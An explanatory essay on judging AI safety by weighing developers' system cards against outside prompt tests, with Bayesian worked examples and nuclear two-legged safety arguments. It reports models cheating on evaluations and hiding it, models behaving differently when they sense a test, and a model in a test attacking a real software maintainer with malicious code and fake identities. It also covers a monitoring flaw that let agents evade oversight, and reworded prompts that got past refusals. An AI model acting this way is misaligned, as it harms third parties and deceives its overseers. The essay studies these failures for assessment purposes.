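Graders miss things too. To measure how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tasks, AISI had a model read the full record of each run. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed some cheating, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. If the monitor caught four cases in five (an invented figure), the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 16%, rather than the 12.6% that AISI reported.

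The US standards agency NIST had people review every case of successful cheating it reported from a similar search. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the search missed, as NIST acknowledges. Finding those would require people to read a sample of the unflagged runs, which is tedious when nearly all of them contain no cheating.

### When a prompt looks like a test

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson designed an experiment to measure this while changing as little as possible. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 requests and paired each paraphrase with three different introductions. These described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. Seven responses to each combination made 840 responses per model. The model that graded the responses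 never saw the introductions, so they could not affect the grading directly.

OLMo-3-Instruct was more careful when it was told about an evaluation:

| Introduction | Refused | Complied harmfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The 4-point difference in refusals between the evaluation and the live user could easily be due to chance. The difference in harmful compliance is more convincing because it went the same way for six requests and was zero for the other 14.

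The other four chat models, from Mistral, Microsoft and Meta, did the reverse, refusing 7 to 20 percentage points less often when the introduction mentioned an evaluation than when it mentioned a live user. The base version of OLMo 3, which has not had the training that turns it into an assistant, also refused less often in the evaluation case, so the training apparently reversed the effect. Burnat and Davidson suspect that the training data contained many refusals of test-like prompts, but they have not examined the data.

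How much the models appear to differ depends on the grader. Burnat and Davidson regraded all the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. OLMo-3-Instruct still looked more careful under evaluation, but most of the differences between it and the other models were no longer statistically significant. The original grader in effect checked whether the model had helped with a harmful task, while Llama Guard checks whether the response contains unsafe material, so the same response can pass one check and fail the other.

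This was a pilot with small models, and Burnat and Davidson plan a version with 480 requests. Because the introduction said "safety evaluation", the models may have reacted to the word "safety" rather than to being tested. A change in behaviour is also not evidence that a model is trying to deceive anyone. But the models changed in opposite directions, which is still a problem for assessors, because a correction that suits OLMo-3-Instruct would make the error for Llama worse. If every model had behaved a bit better under test, an assessor could have lowered all the scores and kept the ranking.

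### Answers and actions

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss one that casts the model as a babysitter and offers two options, exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe as the parents asked. Almost any model can identify the answer the tester wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such questionnaires are poor evidence about agents, which can carry out the actions described.

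They say a tester who draws conclusions about safety from a questionnaire has to assume that a model's answers predict its behaviour once it has tools and the software that runs them, and that its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in others. They concentrate on the first assumption and give four reasons to doubt it.

A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those it would receive as a working agent. The questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to infer the replacement from an email about an upgrade, mixed in with unrelated messages and policy documents, and nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice.

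The agent also has no list of options, and builds its own course of action from small steps, many of which look harmless on their own. Because it adapts to the result of each step, it may arrive at a harmful plan that it would never have chosen from a list. The surrounding software often gives it a memory and prompts it to plan, which can change how it reasons about the same facts.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this with experiments by other researchers. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation have often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is open. A questionnaire could predict behaviour reasonably well for some models, but the people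 who rely on it should have to show that it does.

Their objection is much weaker against a test like SORRY-Bench. If the hazard is that a model will write dangerous instructions, then writing them in response to a prompt is the harmful act itself, and the tester doesn't need to infer anything from what the model says it would do. The objection does apply when someone uses a high refusal rate in chat as evidence of how an agent with access to a company's computers will behave.

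In one test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. When its early attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July 2026 from unusual data transfers, not from the test's results.

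In October AISI published a follow-up, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", based on replays of the scenario. When asked separately, the model often said that the attack would be harmful. Yet it went on attacking in the replays, and telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic similarly found in its own review that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even after being told that real developers were involved.

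One possible explanation is that the model did not believe this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning from the original incident in which the model decided that the website was probably real, but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. If so, it could sincerely say that attacking a real person would be harmful while attacking someone it thought was fictional. That would make the model less callous, but the questionnaire would be no more useful, because a tester who relied on the model's answers would still have expected it to leave the maintainer alone.

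AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. Statements that they were being tested were also more common in their outputs, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

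## Why assessors use both kinds of evidence

The argument for combining documents with prompt tests has four premises. Each kind of evidence can reveal facts that the other can't. Documents help testers decide what to test and how to interpret the results. Developers have a reason to write accurately if they expect outsiders to test their claims. Documents and tests go wrong in different ways, so when they agree, it's less likely that both are misleading. The argument depends most on this last premise, which is also the hardest to establish.

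### Facts that only one kind reaches

Prompts can't reveal a company's internal practices, and documents contain only what the developer looked for and chose to publish. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the popular tests miss. They started from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models need to evaluate, including skill at cyberattacks and collusion with other AI systems.

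Prandi and colleagues compared this list with 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, five of which appear in large developers' reports. They used a language model to sort the questions by what they test, after validating the method on 597 questions labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether models state falsehoods, and 31.2% tested whether they perform unreliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

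The zero partly reflects which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Almost 60% of the questions came from MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, and nobody would expect an exam to measure whether a model can copy itself. They also left out coding benchmarks. Other tests address some of the missing risks. METR, for example, gives models long software and research tasks to judge how close they are to automating AI research. The study is good evidence against relying on popular benchmarks alone, as Prandi and colleagues conclude, but some of the gaps should be filled with better tests rather than documents.

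Outsiders cannot detect other gaps through tests run from an ordinary account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one that METR found at Anthropic. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that agent much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

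This flaw couldn't have appeared in Anthropic's documents either, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Assessors therefore can't learn some important facts from either documents or outside prompts, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments. In these, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and internal documents, and they usually work in its offices.

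### How documents change the reading of a test

METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

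The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

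METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. With only its own test results, METR would have had trouble ruling out a very large jump in ability.

Documents can matter even when the measurement is fairly clear. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting cheating as success would have raised this only to 3 hours 50 minutes. But the estimate would be badly misleading if OpenAI had trained the model to hide what it could do, or had withheld a tool that made it much more capable. METR therefore listed the assumptions behind its assessment and paired each with a statement from OpenAI. For instance, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and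 that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for the assessment that they were true. It had used a similar "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. That's reasonable, since a specific written assurance is some evidence, but test results are no longer fully independent of the developer when their interpretation relies on its assurances.

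Testers need information about a model as well as access to it. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers who sign the European Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators both model access and material such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results.

Embedded evaluators can also ask follow-up questions and compare a developer's statements with what they see in practice. In July and August 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing and requested a more complete set of transcripts. Otherwise, they might have mistaken a gap in the data for good behaviour.

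The evaluators still couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### Whether testing keeps documents accurate

A developer who expects outsiders to check a figure plausibly has a reason to get it right. That reason is stronger when the check is more likely to expose an error.

Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a tester sends 97 of them. The tester will challenge the claim if the model complies with four or more, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the claim were true. If the real rate is 10%, the tester will challenge the claim about 99% of the time, but if it is 3%, only about a third of the time. A small outside test therefore deters developers from understating the rate tenfold much better than it deters them from understating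 it threefold.

Scrutiny can also discourage openness, as can marking a company down for failures it discloses. Charnock and colleagues worry that while embedded assessments remain voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on legal and reputational risks it could avoid by refusing. They think it may also gain credibility by accepting, however.

Outside review, like testing, can keep a developer's documents accurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Drawing on some non-public material from Anthropic, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A careful reader can catch a bad argument that no prompt would expose, so the need to keep documents accurate is better treated as a reason for outside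 scrutiny in general than for testing alone.

### Whether the errors are independent

Developers may leave out embarrassing results, and testers may choose the wrong prompts. There's no obvious reason for these mistakes to happen together. If they were the only possible mistakes, agreement between a system card and an outside test would be quite reassuring.

Some problems can affect both kinds of evidence, though. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can mislead both the developer and the outside tester. The two may also use the same public benchmark, in which case its flaws affect the results of each.

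Outside testers often depend on the developer too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI makes the final decision on what its system cards include from outside evaluators' reports.

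A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Safe systems have favourable documents 90% of the time, and unsafe ones 60% of the time, since a developer can write a good system card for a bad model. Safe systems pass the tests 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

Now imagine 2,000 systems, half of them safe. The tests pass 950 safe systems and 200 unsafe ones, so a system that passes has a 950 in 1,150 chance of being safe, or 83%. Of the systems that pass, 855 safe ones and 120 unsafe ones also have favourable documents. That raises the chance to 855 in 975, or 88%. The full results are:

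| Documents | Tests | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Chance that a system is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | Passed | 855 | 120 | 88% |
| Unfavourable | Passed | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| Favourable | Failed | 45 | 480 | 9% |
| Unfavourable | Failed | 5 | 320 | 2% |

The same answer comes from multiplying odds. The assessor starts at odds of 1 to 1. Passing the tests multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and favourable documents multiply them by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5:

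1 × 4.75 × 1.5 = 7.125

Odds of 7.125 to 1 are a probability of 88%.

If a system passes the tests, favourable documents raise its chance of being safe by only about 5 percentage points, while unfavourable ones lower it by 28. An assessor with these numbers should therefore read the documents mainly for unfavourable evidence. If a system fails the tests, favourable documents raise its chance of being safe only from 6% to 9%.

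The calculation assumes that, among safe systems, those with favourable documents are no more likely than the rest to pass the tests, and that the same is true among unsafe systems. If the documents only repeat the results of the same tests, every system that passes will also have favourable documents, and the chance stays at 83%. If half of the documents do this and the assessor can't tell which half, the chance rises only to 85%.

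The assessor's confidence that a system is safe also depends on how often unsafe systems have favourable documents. If 85% of them do, instead of 60%, independent documents leave that confidence at 83%, almost the same as after the tests alone. If only 30% do, the tests and documents together raise it to 93%. A detailed description of failures that an unsafe developer would struggle to fake is therefore much stronger evidence than a general statement that the developer is committed to safety.

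### Two-legged safety arguments

Engineers faced this problem long before large language models existed. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor has to be extremely reliable, but this is hard to prove. The safety case for this software at the Sizewell B power station in England used a two-legged argument, meaning two separate lines of reasoning for the same claim. Engineers had little theory about how much the second leg strengthens the argument until Bloomfield and Littlewood's *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) began to provide some.

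In a later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a common pairing of arguments that is much like combining documents with prompt tests. One argument uses indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other uses direct evaluation of the finished system.

Each kind of evidence depends on assumptions. For example, 4,603 tests without a failure can justify 99% confidence that a protection system will fail less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act, but only if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet in real use. An engineer who is only 99% sure that they do has about 2% doubt about the claim instead of 1%. More tests can't remove the doubt that comes from the assumption. Similarly, a million refused prompts would do little to reassure someone who suspects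 that a model only behaves well when it recognises a test.

A second leg can help here because it has different assumptions. Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption, and would leave 10% doubt even if its assumption were true. To be cautious, Bloomfield and Littlewood count the safety claim as false whenever a single leg's assumption is false. One leg then gives

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 = 0.19

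or 19% doubt, which is 81% confidence. With two legs, what matters is the chance r that both assumptions are false. If two sound legs are no better than one, the doubt is

0.10 × (1 − r) + r

If the assumptions are independent, r is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 5%, confidence is 85.5%. If the two assumptions always fail together, r is 10% and confidence is still 81%, so the second leg adds no confidence.

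Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that full independence is realistic. An engineer who discovers that the tests did not resemble real use may wonder what else the team misunderstood. They also cite a study which found that physicists, despite checking one another's work for more than a century, were overconfident about how accurately they knew constants such as the speed of light.

Surprisingly, favourable evidence from a second leg of a safety argument can lower confidence in the claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007) found this in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, which modelled one leg based on tests and another based on formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets its specification. The tests could mislead if the rule for deciding what counts as a failure was wrong, the verification could mislead if the specification was wrong, and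 a single misunderstanding could cause both errors.

The second leg often helped in their model. In one example each leg alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. But Littlewood and Wright also found a set of beliefs with these results:

| Evidence | Confidence that the system is safe enough |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
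| Both | 96.7% |

The expert with these beliefs is almost certain that the specification is correct, but also about 99% sure that the software has some flaw, however small. Verification would almost certainly catch the flaw if the specification were correct, but in this model the software always passes if the specification is wrong. A clean verification result after the clean tests therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the rule for judging the tests is almost certainly wrong too, so the 10,006 clean tests no longer provide much evidence.

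Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. They also could not find a case of the reverse, in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowers confidence.

A developer's report of no failures could likewise be evidence that an AI system is unsafe. In the earlier example, systems that passed the tests had an 83% chance of being safe. Suppose that their developers' documents report no failures for 30% of the safe systems, because careful developers usually find something, and for 60% of the unsafe ones, because broken graders find nothing. A report of no failures would then lower the chance that a system is safe from 83% to about 70%.

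METR reasons similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, including cheating and attempts to conceal it, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models appear much better behaved, METR could become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record would be reassuring only if outsiders had some other reason to think that the monitoring still worked.

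### The British nuclear precedent

British nuclear regulation puts the two-legged argument into practice. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, calls the legs "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building". For the first, the operator must show that the developers worked to a high standard from the initial specification to the finished system. For the second, a team independent of the supplier examines the final product, how it was made and the supplier's own testing.

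Inspectors may ask less of one leg if the other is strong, but the guide says that "both legs need to be sound". An excellent development process can't make up for failed independent checks of the product.

According to the guide, if the independent checks find a significant number of faults, inspectors should doubt the production process as well as the product. Besides correcting the faults, the operator has to re-examine the process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. An AI developer would not meet this standard just by fixing its model's behavior on every prompt where an outside tester caught it misbehaving.

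To keep the same mistake from affecting both legs, ONR wants the independent team to use different methods from the supplier wherever this is reasonably practicable. If a supplier uses a technique to make up for a weakness in its process, the independent team should not just repeat that technique. For AI, this would mean that outside testers write new prompts and use a different grader, where they can, instead of rerunning the benchmark in the system card.

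The comparison with AI is imperfect. ONR's independent team checks the production process as well as the product, and some of its methods require the source code. An outsider who reads a system card and sends prompts to a public service neither checks the production process nor has the source code, so the nuclear pairing is closer to an embedded assessment than to most current AI assessments. A reactor protection system also has a narrow job and a detailed specification, whereas nobody has a comparably exact account of what a general-purpose language model should do, or of all the requests it will receive. Even in the nuclear case, ONR considers one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands the best anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. Showing this by testing alone, with 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 tests without a failure.

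### The danger of false reassurance

Critics of pairing can accept this arithmetic and still object that people won't do it, and will feel twice as sure when they see two favourable results. In the earlier example, favourable documents alone leave 40% doubt and passing tests alone leave 17%. Somebody who multiplies the two gets 7% doubt, or 93% confidence. The right answer is 88% if the documents are independent of the tests, and 83% if they only repeat what the tests show. Adding a weak second source could then lead someone to release a system that the tests alone would not have justified releasing.

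A hurried reader may count METR and OpenAI as two independent sources on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on the model before publication. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidentiality, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

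Littlewood and Wright ask whether it would be better to divide a budget between two legs or spend it all on a larger test. In the earlier example, if only 10% of unsafe systems could pass the tests, instead of 20%, the tests would give 90% confidence without any documents. That is more than the original tests and documents give together. An assessor who can improve the tests that much should probably do so before spending months on a scoring scheme for system cards.

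This is a strong objection to counting favourable sources, but a weaker one to using documents at all. Documents are often quick to read, and in the example they were most useful when they were unfavourable. An assessor who ignored them would treat the 175 systems that passed the tests but had unfavourable documents as 83% likely to be safe, when the true figure is 54%. An assessor also can't use better prompts to find out whether the developer monitors its internal agents.

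Assessors can guard against false reassurance by asking, before they read a favourable document, how likely an unsafe developer would have been to publish the same thing. This likelihood is hard to quantify. Bloomfield and Littlewood call assigning values to such models a "huge difficulty", and Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, are still proposing new methods for estimating how much confidence a safety argument provides. But a rough answer is enough to stop someone from giving a general promise the same weight as a test. Assessors can also show which conclusions depend on the developer's word, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A reader who distrusts one of OpenAI's assurances can then find the assumption it supports and judge how much of METR's conclusion holds without it.

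## Turning a published claim into a prompt test

METR took OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on trust and used them to interpret its own tests. Moshood and colleagues instead try to disprove a developer's statements. Their method, LEST, starts from sentences in a system card and searches for a model response that contradicts one of them. They tried it on the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, covering mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias.

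Most of the statements they started with dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate statements picked out by software | 178 |
| Safety claims, after the researchers read the candidates | 56 |
| Claims that prompts can test | 29 |
| Testable claims with a suitable benchmark prompt | 17 |
| Of those, claims for which refusal is the right pass criterion | 9 |
| Claims with a confirmed counterexample | 6 |

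Six out of nine sounds damning, but four of the six contradictions come from a single response by Claude.

### Finding the claims

Someone has to decide which sentences in a system card are claims about the model, because developers don't write system cards as lists of requirements. Moshood and colleagues used software to select the relevant sections and split them into single statements. Three of the researchers then read all 178 statements independently and excluded 122. They kept statements that the model has some property or behaves in some way, and excluded plans for the future, example prompts, advice to users and descriptions of how a test worked. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

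The software was less reliable, finding only 10 of the 15 sections that the researchers considered relevant, although the five it missed contained no claim that a refusal test could contradict. In sections of test results, it looked for sentences containing both a number and a verb about performance, so it could miss a result that appears only in a table. This may help explain why all 25 claims from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) concern harmful and violent content. The card also has a table of results from simulated conversations with difficult users, in which 98.1% of the model's messages about mental health and 93.7% of those about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policies.

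Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, found 74 claims in that one card, partly because they covered every subject in it. They worked backwards from each claim to the requirement it seemed to serve, such as resisting jailbreaks, and arrived at 22 requirements, but they ran no tests. The requirement on chemical and biological capabilities is supported by 29 claims. The requirement that GPT-5 be fair is supported by only one claim, a benchmark result, and the card doesn't define fairness.

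A map like this can help a tester decide what to test. Another test of fairness would probably add more to public knowledge of GPT-5 than another test of its biology knowledge. The map also shows which claims matter most to the developer's overall case. Khuu and colleagues found seven claims that each support the same eight requirements, so an error in one of the seven would weaken the argument for all eight.

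However, Khuu and colleagues reconstructed the requirements, and the wording "GPT-5 shall be fair" is theirs, not OpenAI's. A failed fairness test would be a reason to worry about GPT-5, but it would not show that OpenAI had published something false.

### Which claims prompts can test

Moshood and colleagues judged 20 of Anthropic's 31 claims prompt-testable, but only 9 of OpenAI's 25. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned behaviour inside the model or an evaluation that outsiders can't reproduce. Another six described a single component, such as a filter, but outsiders can see only what the whole system does. For the last three, the researchers couldn't think of a prompt that would show whether the claim was true.

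The standard is fairly easy to meet, because a claim with a measurable rate normally counts as testable. An outsider can collect evidence relevant to Anthropic's 97.98% harmless rate, but can't recalculate the rate without Anthropic's prompts and grader.

Moshood and colleagues advise developers to describe behaviour that outsiders can observe. This is good advice for claims about behaviour, but a card that described only observable behaviour would leave out training and internal monitoring, which outsiders can learn about only from the developer.

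### Matching claims to prompts

Moshood and colleagues selected their 97 prompts from the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Of these, 62 cover harmful and violent content, 22 cover fairness and bias, and 13 cover mental health and self-harm.

A prompt can be about the same subject as a claim without testing it. For example, Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was slightly less reliable than its predecessor at recognising coded references to suicide. An open request for dangerous information about suicide would not test this, because it contains no coded reference. So three researchers compared each claim with the prompts on its subject, and matched a prompt to a claim only if at least two of them thought the response would be relevant evidence.

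Twelve of the 29 testable claims had no suitable prompt. Even if a model refused every prompt in the set, its refusals would not be evidence about those twelve, so it would be wrong to count them as having passed a test.

### Choosing the pass criterion

The tester also has to decide which response would count against the claim. Moshood and colleagues' only criterion was whether the model refused a harmful request but complied with a reworded version of it. That result counts against a claim that the model refuses such requests. They also found a claim that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts even without extensive jailbreaks. The same result doesn't count against this claim, which predicts compliance.

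Other claims concern whether a response is accurate or supportive, and checking for a refusal can't test either. The researchers judged that refusal was the right criterion for 11 of the 29 testable claims, and nine of the 11 had a suitable prompt. Their agreement on this question was the weakest in the study (kappa = 0.46), so three other people might have counted noticeably more or fewer than nine claims.

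Developers can get the criterion wrong in their own tests. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on OpenAI's hate benchmark, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit these translations, so the grader had been stricter than the policy it was supposed to apply.

OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, requires a model responding to a dangerous situation to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), several models instead explained how to perform CPR, and automated judges marked them down for it. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the wording of the rule and missed its purpose, which was to prevent imminent harm. An assessor who wants to know whether the models are safe should ignore those failures,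 but the decision is harder if the aim is to find out whether they follow the document as written. In that case, the best response may be to ask OpenAI to rewrite the rule.

### Rewording the prompts

A model that refuses one version of a request may answer another. Moshood and colleagues therefore used software to vary the 97 prompts in seven ways, including substituting synonyms, paraphrasing the whole request, and replacing one identity group with another. The software often made several changes in a row. It rejected results that were ungrammatical or, for most kinds of change, too far from the original in meaning. The researchers sent the remaining 1,836 reworded prompts to both models.

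The software generated prompts without using the models' responses, so it could not search for wordings that worked. The test therefore covers ordinary variation in phrasing, and a determined attacker would probably find more effective prompts. The researchers also checked a sample of 150 rewordings, and only 66% met their standard for being understandable.

### Checking the failures by hand

The three automated classifiers flagged, by majority vote, 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but seemed to comply with a reworded one. Three researchers then read every flagged case to check whether the reworded prompt kept the original's harmful intent and whether the model had actually complied.

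In 159 cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent. The researchers were sure that it remained in only 88, and the rest were unclear or disputed. They then judged the responses in those 88 cases and in 47 where the intent was unclear. Of these 135 responses, 94 did not comply with the request at all, and 22 were unclear or produced no majority judgment. That left 19 confirmed failures, or 6.1% of the 312.

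False alarms are to be expected when rewording accidentally makes some requests harmless, because a well-behaved model should answer those requests and a search for compliance will then flag the answers. In the sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged prompts. The two models gave 3,417 responses to reworded versions of prompts that they had originally refused. If a tenth of those rewordings were harmless, about 340 responses could be flagged without either model doing anything wrong, far more than a rare failure would produce.

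Unchecked flags could also mislead someone comparing the two models. On mental health, the classifiers flagged 45 responses from GPT-5.5 and 15 from Claude, out of 474 each, which made GPT-5.5 look three times worse. The researchers confirmed none of GPT-5.5's flags and one of Claude's. That removes the threefold difference, but a single confirmed flag is too little evidence to rank Claude below GPT-5.5.

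Moshood and colleagues also reran each flagged prompt four times, and the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliance. Most flags were therefore not one-off results. But rerunning a prompt can't reveal a false alarm caused by a harmless prompt or by a classifier's consistent mistake, so it doesn't replace reading the responses.

The human check has weaknesses too. Agreement among the researchers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56. They also read only the responses the classifiers had flagged, so the count of 19 leaves out any real failures among the other 3,105.

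### From confirmed failures back to claims

Each confirmed failure counts against whatever claims the researchers had matched to its original prompt, provided that the claim is about the same model. Arranging the published counts by model and subject gives this:

| Model and subject | Claims tested by refusal | Claims contradicted | Confirmed failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, mental health and self-harm | 5 | 4 | 1 |
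| Claude, harmful and violent content | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude, fairness and bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful and violent content | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, fairness and bias | 0 | 0 | 4 |

One response about mental health contradicted four claims because all four were matched to the same prompt. Claude's six failures on violent content contradicted no claims because their prompts matched neither of the two claims. GPT-5.5's four failures on fairness had no claims to contradict. So at least 10 of the 19 failures contradicted no claim, and the number of contradicted claims is a poor measure of how badly a model behaved.

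Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" for the three claims with no confirmed failure. They do not call these claims verified, because a claim that a model always refuses something covers every possible wording of the request, and no set of prompts can include them all. One checked response can refute such a claim.

A claim about a rate already allows for failures. Anthropic reports that 99.05% of Opus 4.8's responses to single risky messages about suicide and self-harm were harmless, so about one in 105 was not, and a reader of the card should expect to find a harmful response. Claude had one confirmed failure among 474 reworded mental health prompts, a rate of 0.2%, which is lower than Anthropic's published rate of 0.95%. If the prompts were independent, it would take about nine failures to cast serious doubt on Anthropic's figure, since a model with a true failure rate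 of 0.95% would fail nine or more times in only about 4% of such tests.

This comparison is rough because the 474 prompts are variations on only 12 originals, all of which Claude had refused, and Anthropic's test used different prompts in seven languages. But it shows how the same response can refute "Claude refuses these requests" without refuting "Claude almost always refuses these requests." Much of Anthropic's section on mental health consists of rates and comparisons with earlier models, so the exact wording of the four contradicted claims matters a lot.

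GPT-5.5's score of 97.9% for violent wrongdoing in OpenAI's card also comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A few failures on a different set of hard prompts would neither confirm nor contradict the score.

Nine of the 22 requirements that Khuu and colleagues inferred for GPT-5 refer to earlier models, for example that it should hallucinate less than they do. To check a comparison like this, a tester would have to run the old and new models on the same prompts, because a single response from GPT-5 couldn't show whether it hallucinates less.

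### Whether the reading is fair to the developers

The contradicted claim about fairness comes from Anthropic's discussion of BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 72.1% of the questions that contained enough information to answer, down from 81.3% for its predecessor. In about 97% of its errors on these questions, it answered that the matter could not be determined. Anthropic concluded that this makes the model less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

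Moshood and colleagues acknowledge that context but treat the final words as a general claim about the model. In their counterexample, Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs about one ethnic group, then listed slurs about another when the request was reworded. It did the same in all four repeats.

That is inconsistent, and a user could reasonably complain about it. But Anthropic wrote that the habit of declining to answer BBQ questions "does not produce" unfair outputs, and a list of slurs given in reply to a different kind of request has no bearing on that. One could argue that a company should write safety claims that remain true out of context, since people will quote them that way. This is a good reason for Anthropic to add "on this benchmark" next time, but not to count the sentence as false.

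Without that claim, five of eight claims are contradicted, and four of the five still depend on one response. The fifth is OpenAI's. The study provides much stronger evidence that both models' refusals depend somewhat on wording. Of the 167 combinations of model and original prompt that the researchers could test this way, 11 (6.6%) produced at least one confirmed failure.

Moshood and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They covered two models and three subjects with 97 original prompts, and the results could differ for other models or subjects. Deciding what counts as a claim, and which prompts test it, is partly subjective. They also didn't measure how many claims their software missed in the sections it read.

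### Testing models against their specifications

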